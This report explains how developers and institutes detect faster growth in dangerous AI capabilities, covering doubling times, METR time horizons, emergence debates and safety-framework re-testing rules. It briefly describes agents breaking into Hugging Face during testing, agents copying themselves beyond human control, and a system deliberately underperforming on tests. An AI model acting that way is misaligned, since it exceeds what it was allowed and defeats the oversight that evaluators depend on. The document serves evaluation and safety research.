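# Detecting and responding to accelerating progress in dangerous AI capabilities

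## What it means for a dangerous capability to speed up

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or if a model used them without permission. Testers want to know what models can do today, but they also have good reason to track how quickly these capabilities are improving, because every response takes time. For example, hospitals have to replace old software, legislatures have to pass laws, and laboratories have to develop vaccines. The faster a capability improves, the less time people have to finish this work before the capability can cause severe harm.

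Testers group related abilities into domains. One domain is cyber-offence, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which people fear could be used to shut down a power grid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Another domain is biological research assistance, which could help someone without training produce a dangerous virus. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI systems already help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was once beyond them.

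Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do. A foreign state could use it to sway voters through thousands of tailored conversations, though Bengio and colleagues find that real-world manipulation with AI is not yet widespread. Autonomous agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human oversight. The danger is that they do things no one authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking skill. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses that attack alongside a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

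### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a capability is how capable systems are now. The rate is how fast that level is rising, and acceleration means that the rate is increasing. Many measures of AI capability grow roughly exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. The rate of such growth is easiest to state as a doubling time, the time a measure takes to double. A shorter doubling time means faster growth.

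It is easy to mistake exponential growth for acceleration. Suppose that models can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every eight months. After eight months the figure is two hours, then four, then eight, then 16. Each step adds more hours than the one before, so a chart with an ordinary axis curves steeply upward and seems to show progress getting faster and faster. In proportional terms nothing has changed: every step is one doubling in eight months. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same points lie on a straight line. If L is the level at time t, L₀ the level at the start and d the doubling time, then

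L = L₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ L = log₂ L₀ + t/d.

The second equation describes a line with slope 1/d. For tracking AI, acceleration means that this line bends upward as d shrinks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found such a bend in cyber-offence, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

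Steady exponential growth can still be dangerous, but a planner who knows the doubling time can predict when the capability will reach each future level. If the doubling time then shortens, the capability will reach each of those levels sooner than predicted.

A threshold is a stated level or rate of capability at which stronger safeguards are due. It can be a number or a description, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. A trigger is an observable event or result that obliges someone to act, for example by testing a model again or restricting access to it. Because tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to build, a developer may decide to act at a level well below the capability it is worried about. The gap between the two is the safety margin.

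A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so if every new model gets 98%, the scores stay flat however fast the models are improving.

### The arithmetic of lead time

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a threshold is 16 times today's level. That is four doublings away, so the time left is four times the doubling time. Suppose also that a defence takes 24 months to build, that work on it starts today, and that a developer tests its models every six months. The doubling times are real estimates for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI's estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

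| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the threshold | 32 months | about 19 months |
| The 24-month defence is ready | 8 months early | about 5 months late |
| Capability when the defence is ready | half the threshold | about twice the threshold |
| Growth between tests six months apart | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

Even a speed-up that begins partway through can make a defence late. If capability doubles once in eight months, as the planners expected, and then three more times at 4.7 months each, it reaches the threshold after about 22 months. The 24-month defence is then late, even though the planners' estimate of the pace was correct when they made it.

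Faster doubling also reduces the warning time that a safety margin provides. Suppose a developer sets its alarm at half the capability level it fears and tests every six months. If capability is just below the alarm at one test and doubles every eight months, it will still be below the feared level at the next test. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will pass both the alarm and the feared level before the next test. A wider margin helps. An alarm set at a quarter of the feared level gives 16 months of warning when capability doubles every eight months. To get the same warning at the faster pace, the developer would have to set the alarm at less than a tenth of the feared level, where false alarms are much more likely.

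This arithmetic wrongly treats capability as a single quantity. Doubling is a meaningful measure of task length, but a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. When a threshold is described in words rather than given as a number, nobody can say how many doublings away it is. The calculation is useful for showing how lead time depends on the pace of progress, but it cannot predict when a catastrophe would happen.

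### What defenders lose when the pace picks up

Governments respond more slowly than other defenders. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A rule can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. They give the example of rules that apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it. Developers have since found ways to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, and rules based only on training do not cover that gain.

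Test results also go out of date. A round of tests covers particular models, run with the techniques available at the time, and better techniques can later make the same models more capable. Even a recent result is an imperfect guide, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Estimates of the pace of progress also become outdated. For example, AISI's figure for cyber tasks fell by about two fifths in three months.

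Evidence of actual harm takes even longer to gather, because researchers have to wait for people to use a system, collect data on what happened and work out what caused it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since developers hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons not to share it.

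The dilemma would exist at any speed, but faster progress makes it worse. Over the course of a careful year-long study, the best models become 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every eight months, and almost six times as capable if it doubles every 4.7 months. The study's findings may be sound and still describe systems that attackers have stopped using. Bengio and colleagues draw no policy conclusion from this, because their mandate is to assess the science. The dilemma is a reason to doubt that waiting is the neutral choice, but it does not justify acting early in every case.

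Speed also affects how long only a few actors have a dangerous capability. The cost of training the most capable model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls dramatically. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this fact. Policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever systems are currently the most capable, can concentrate on a handful of enormous computing clusters. Policies that restrict a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, become less effective over time. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

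She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. She thinks trying to keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists forever would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

Her alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help operators of critical infrastructure rework their cyber defences, or prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued more generally for reducing the harm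 a capability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling which systems developers build.

Delaying the release of freely downloadable models lengthens a buffer by postponing the date when a capability becomes common, and Toner supports modest delays of this kind. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting preparation start sooner.

A general speed-up shortens the buffer if the developers who follow stay a fixed number of doublings behind the leaders. A lag of two doublings, for example, falls from 16 months to about nine when the doubling time drops from eight months to 4.7. If followers instead stay a fixed number of months behind, the buffer keeps its length, but more new capabilities arrive during it. Toner acknowledges this weakness in her argument. If several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly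 like our chances". A new technique might also make models that are already widely available much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She still prefers preparation to a permanent clampdown. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### The case that adoption matters more

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise that the pace of capability progress is what we should monitor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that a new method must first become a product, then people must adopt it, and firms and laws must adapt to it, and that each stage can only happen so fast. Factory owners gained little from electric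 power for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that because benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI, the speed of progress in methods "is not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

Test scores can also overstate how useful an AI system is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and measures little of the rest of a lawyer's work. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis appeared accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. If tests overstate usefulness this much, a doubled test score may correspond to a much smaller change in real-world effects.

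In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They argue that people can intervene at many points along the long chain from capability to impact, and so "don't have to fret as much" about the speed of development.

The argument from slow adoption is strong for jobs and the economy but weaker for deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing damage. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) explains that slow adoption was its authors' argument about the labour market. It says that what matters for misuse is the balance between offence and defence, and society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

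Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about that balance. Programs called fuzzers, which hunt for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people at finding vulnerabilities for years. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly a defensive tool. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and master hands-on skills that no chatbot can supply, and governments can put obstacles at each of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reject heavy restrictions on AI models partly because they think what the public can use is at most a few months behind the frontier.

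Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Toner than the titles suggest, since both sides want the effort to go into preparation. They disagree mainly about how much the pace should worry anyone, and the argument that adoption is slow partly undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. Defenders are organisations, such as the schools, hospitals and power companies that they describe as badly defended. These organisations have to find money, buy tools, train staff and patch old systems, all of which happens as slowly as their essay describes. A small criminal group faces few of those delays, so in cyber-offence slow adoption makes a short doubling time more worrying. In biology, where the attacker also has to get past physical obstacles, a jump in test scores is a weaker indication of how soon an attack could come.

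The July attack on Hugging Face does not fit the scheme well either, because OpenAI was testing the agents and the harm came before any customer had adopted them.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

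## 2022 to 2024: re-testing models as computing power grows

The first rules for repeating dangerous-capability tests tied each new round to growth in computing power. Developers had found that a language model's average error at predicting text falls in a regular way, described by scaling laws, as they train it with more computation. This lets them predict a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones. In 2022 it was less clear whether particular abilities also improve smoothly. Smooth improvement would let testers anticipate a dangerous ability, but if abilities appear suddenly, a model could look harmless in every test and a somewhat larger one could be dangerous.

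### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large models did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. One such ability was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² computing operations, and then their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³.

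Another example shows how easy it is to misread why a model fails. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM without the design changes they had proposed but with several times more computation, and it beat chance.

If abilities really do emerge in this way, a low score for today's model is weak evidence that the next model will also score low. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal for safety testing, cited Wei and colleagues when it warned that developers often fail to foresee new capabilities. It also said that a developer could train a model skilled in cyber-offence or weapons design without trying to.

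In 2023 three Stanford researchers offered a different explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, then

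chance of a fully correct answer = p⁵.

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the effect worse, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed jumps came, and found that more than 92% of those jumps had been measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced new "emergent" abilities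 in image-processing systems by choosing a harsh enough score.

Schaeffer found this reassuring. He said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. In their own data, the probability that models gave to correct answers rose with model size even where the headline score stayed flat. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

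Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps in performance on two large multiple-choice exams, even with continuous scores, once a model's average prediction error fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

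Schaeffer later found that smooth scores do not always make abilities predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the raw probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose closely in step with training computation for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options on offer, the share fell to about 40%, because a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 10% to 20% while that of one wrong answer climbs from 5% to 30%, the model gets the question wrong despite giving the right answer a higher probability than before.

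For early warning, the practical lesson from the 2023 paper is to give partial credit and ask enough questions to detect progress before the headline score moves. The danger itself can still rise suddenly, because many kinds of harm are all-or-nothing, like the strict scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attacks, and one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. A tester measuring single steps would see only a modest improvement, even though far more attacks would succeed. Testers therefore need partial-credit scores to forecast progress and strict scores to judge how dangerous a model is now.

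### Testing again after a set amount of growth

This dispute was still unsettled when the leading developers wrote their first safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Because of this uncertainty, they decided to test at intervals small enough that a model could not change too much in between. They measured the intervals in effective compute, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 defines as a measure combining model size, the amount of training data, better algorithms and computing power. A developer that gets the same result from half the computation has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

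*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the different re-testing intervals that three AI companies chose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published as a draft in 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and after any algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and set a maximum number of months between tests. Google DeepMind chose a sixfold rise and added a test for every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's main training run.

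The length of these intervals depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 12 × log k / log 5 months to grow by a factor of k. The table also shows a faster case, in which better algorithms add a further threefold gain each year (an illustrative figure).

| Rise in effective compute | Growing 5-fold a year | Growing 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | about 5 months | about 3 months |
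| Fourfold (Anthropic) | about 10 months | about 6 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | about 13 months | about 8 months |

If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it triples over a thirteen-month gap between tests. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows sevenfold. Google DeepMind's separate three-month rule was therefore very important.

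### Early warnings and the margin between tests

Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk without added safeguards. One such level is the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. To leave time for adding safeguards, Google DeepMind planned easier tests, called early warning evaluations. A model should pass them while it would still need at least six times as much effective compute, or three more months of fine-tuning, to reach the critical level.

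This margin matches the interval between tests. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The early warning test must be easy enough for any model above 100 units to pass. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 99 units, just before it would pass. The next test is due after a sixfold rise, at 594 units, when the model passes but is still just short of the dangerous level. If the company instead waited for a tenfold rise, the model could reach 990 units before the next test.

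When a model passes the test, the company follows a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, the 2024 framework called for the company to pause further deployment or development, or to take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached the critical level unprotected. In the worst case above, with compute growing fivefold a year, the company would have only a few days to do this. The margin ensures that a model passes the test before it reaches the critical level, but the time left to respond varies.

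The margin also depends on knowing how far a test result is from the dangerous ability. Testers pick a precursor, an easier ability that appears on the way to the dangerous one, and estimate how much more compute separates the two. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats the size of this gap as an assumption that developers should have to state and defend. It also discusses whether the precursor is necessary. If a model can become dangerous without it, testing for the precursor may give no warning.

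*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways for the warning to fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than testers expected, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next test. Or the two may appear together because a third factor produces both. A developer could avoid the worst of this by testing each model thoroughly for the dangerous ability itself before release, and the paper says this could catch sudden jumps in abilities that people might misuse. But such testing would give no advance notice, and it would not help if the harm happened inside the company during testing.

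### Progress that a compute rule misses

A compute rule works best when larger training runs are the main source of progress. A developer might finish a large model, test it and then spend a year improving it. Engineers train it further on difficult programming problems, give it a web browser and a code editor, and let it use ten times as much computation before it answers. The extra training adds perhaps 30% to the original training compute. The model may now be far better at finding software vulnerabilities, but even a rule that requires a new test whenever training compute doubles would not require one here.

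In principle, effective compute includes better algorithms, so a developer could try to convert these improvements into an equivalent amount of training. Google DeepMind's definition does not list tools or computation at run time. The framework instead accounts for tools by counting abilities that a model would gain from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Testers therefore have to guess what engineers will build over the next few months, and any technique they fail to foresee uses up part of the safety margin.

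OpenAI's rule about algorithmic breakthroughs covers some of this, but only if someone recognises the breakthrough when it happens. Many small improvements might never trigger the rule.

Calendar rules do not have this problem, because they apply whatever the source of progress. But they don't account for its speed, so a margin that was wide enough when the company chose it can become too narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government-run AI project should use both kinds of rule and also require a report whenever a model shows any ability on a fixed list. The combination makes sense because each rule covers some of the others' gaps. For example, a compute rule alone would have missed the cause of the speed-up behind Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, because that speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute.

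### How late could a warning be?

None of the frameworks gave a probability that the tests would miss a dangerous model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model to show what that probability depends on. They place all danger on one scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests exist for each level. Tests above an AI system's true level always fail. Tests at or below it succeed only some of the time, at a rate they call test sensitivity. The evaluators report the highest level at which any test succeeded, so their estimate can be too low but never too high.

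Write y* for the danger threshold, yₜ for the system's true level and r(u) for the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance that testers have not noticed a system crossing the threshold is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ.

The chance of a miss depends on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If r is constant, that chance is exp(−r × d) once the system is d units past the threshold.

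Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold at level 5 and danger that rises by one level per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with one that is a quarter as sensitive, at rates that work out at about 2 and 0.5. The strong tests detect the crossing after half a step on average, while the weak ones take 1.5 steps and have a just under 10% chance of missing it altogether.

They then suppose that nobody has built good tests for the most dangerous systems, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weak tests, the total sensitivity beyond the threshold is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a complete miss is exp(−0.9), or about 40%. The strong tests still miss only about 10% of the time, because they are likely to catch the system between levels 5 and 6. The average lag for the weak tests nevertheless falls slightly, to 1.27 steps, because it counts only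 the crossings that testers eventually detect, and most of those are detected early. Weak tests can therefore have a short average lag and still miss many crossings.

Where testers spend their effort also matters. If they test only around the level that current systems have reached, they fall further behind as capability rises. If they concentrate on the danger threshold, they may not see systems approaching it, and they will have little time to prepare once their tests detect the danger. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between the two. They also find that starting late makes testing harder, because testers must build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is rising.

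The lag in this model is measured in progress rather than months. If progress were twice as fast and the tests stayed equally sensitive, testers would still detect the system at the same distance past the threshold. Faster progress does harm by leaving competing companies less time to build tests for the next levels of danger, so the tests that matter most become less sensitive.

The model is also a reason to be careful about claims that a capability is speeding up. In one of the paper's scenarios, new tests show much faster growth in several dangerous capabilities. Bova and colleagues point out that the pace may really have changed, or the earlier tests may have underestimated the systems all along. Better tests bring the estimate closer to the truth, which can look like acceleration on a chart. Underfunded tests can make progress seem to slow down.

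The numbers are illustrative, and the model is too simple to estimate how late a real company would be. Real dangers do not lie on a single scale, and a system may need several abilities at once to cause serious harm. Real tests also produce false alarms, which the model rules out. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They concluded that it would be hard to infer the sensitivity of those tests from the published results. An AI system that deliberately underperforms would make this harder still, because its failures would be weak evidence of its ability.

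### What has survived of the first rules

Google DeepMind soon dropped its fixed intervals. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, the company says it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", without specifying a sixfold rise or a three-month limit. It also plans to test any of these models that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It kept the early warning evaluations and renamed the result that triggers a response the "alert threshold".

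Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the alert thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. It adds "tracked capability levels", which call for safeguards at a point where harm would be significant but not yet severe, whereas alert thresholds only indicate that a model may be getting close to a critical level. It also introduces assessments of whether an updated model has gained meaningful new capabilities. These assessments address what a tester wants to know more directly than measuring compute does, but they leave more to the company's judgement.

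There is a good case for dropping the sixfold rule, because much progress can come from sources that it misses. But without it, outsiders can no longer tell when a test is overdue. They could in principle check a sixfold rise or a three-month limit, but "regularly" could mean almost anything. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. When companies do not explain their changes, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company is sensibly updating a commitment or backing away from it.

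In the 2025 revision of its rules, Google DeepMind added that it may test more often, or change its alert thresholds, if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It gave no figure for that rate and did not commit to acting. Anthropic went further in 2026 with a policy that made the speed of progress itself a safety threshold.

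## From March 2025: autonomous agents and the length of tasks they complete

Acting on the rate of progress requires a measure that keeps the same units as models improve. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, do not stay useful long enough to provide this. When models approach the maximum score on one, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the scores on the two cannot be compared. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, researchers could not forecast the scores of 2027's models, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

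In March 2025 METR proposed a common unit for measuring tasks, the time a skilled person needs to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to define a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They tested models as agents, with scaffolding that gave them tools. They tracked autonomy partly for safety reasons, because a sufficiently capable agent could carry out complex and dangerous projects, such as developing a weapon or copying itself beyond human control.

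### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

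They then paid professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They measured a task's length as the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks they had no human times, so they estimated the length themselves.

Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a sliding score, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance, so that every run counted as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 100% down to 0%, to each agent's results:

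chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the agent's chance of success is 50%.

To illustrate how to read the curve with invented numbers, suppose an agent's results give h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms.

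| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 0.8. At that length, β(log h − log t) is about 1.39, so the task is 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes. If the next agent has a horizon of four hours and the same β, its success on two-hour tasks is 65%, up from 50%. Doubling the horizon therefore raises reliability fairly modestly on tasks of any one length.

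The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date for the leading models of their time and fit a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

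People often misread time horizons. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) stressed that a horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

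### One table, three doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-tested 14 models on it. METR calculated three doubling times from the results, each based on a different selection of models. The last two columns below are calculated from the new figures. The final column shows how long it would take for horizons to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, starting from the 5.3 hours METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

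| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 14 months |

METR did not re-test any model from before 2023, so the "since 2019" figure for the new tasks combines old results for the earliest models with new results for later ones.

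Someone planning defences would want to know which row to believe, because a long window can hide a real change of pace. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months for five years and then every three and a half months for one year. The average over the 72 months would be one doubling every six months, although the current pace is almost twice as fast as that. A window that starts near the change would show the faster pace.

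Measurement errors can also look like a speed-up when the window is short. Suppose the true doubling time was 200 days throughout, but the tests put the first model in a two-year window at half its true horizon and the last model at twice its true horizon. According to METR's note, its error bars have historically been about that wide. Two years contain 3.65 true doublings, and the errors add two more, so a line between those two models gives a doubling time of 129 days. Over six years, the same errors would give 169 days. Fitting a line through many models reduces the problem, but a short window contains fewer models.

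Changing the tasks altered the measured rate of progress. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Over the 32 months from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons rose 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though the models' abilities had not changed.

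The new tasks cannot explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time also shortens from row to row on the old tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

Another possible cause is the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that two-to-30-minute range, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from later models moving through it.

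Progress beyond the easy stretch still looks fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold rise in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, about five hours, the doubling time is just under five months. To get back to seven months, o1's true horizon would also have to be about twice METR's estimate. That combination is unlikely because the errors tend to go in the same direction, since a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimated horizon. The speed-up since 2024 is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a formal test for a breakpoint would be better evidence than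 a comparison of two models.

The doubling times also change little when the analysis allows for uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks whose length METR had guessed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than the chart suggests.

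When Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts in January 2026, she had to choose between the long-run and short-run trends. The long-run trend implied a best horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

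### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, or the curve has no clear 50% point. By early 2026 it was short of tasks that the best models could not do. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

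A few results can then change the horizon a lot. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and an agent with β = 0.6 solves 11 of them. Its horizon is about 20 hours, and solving two more would raise it to about 33 hours. *How to game the METR plot* raised this problem about an earlier version of the chart, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models of the time. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which developers deliberately train their models to do, so a longer horizon might partly reflect practice at such exercises.

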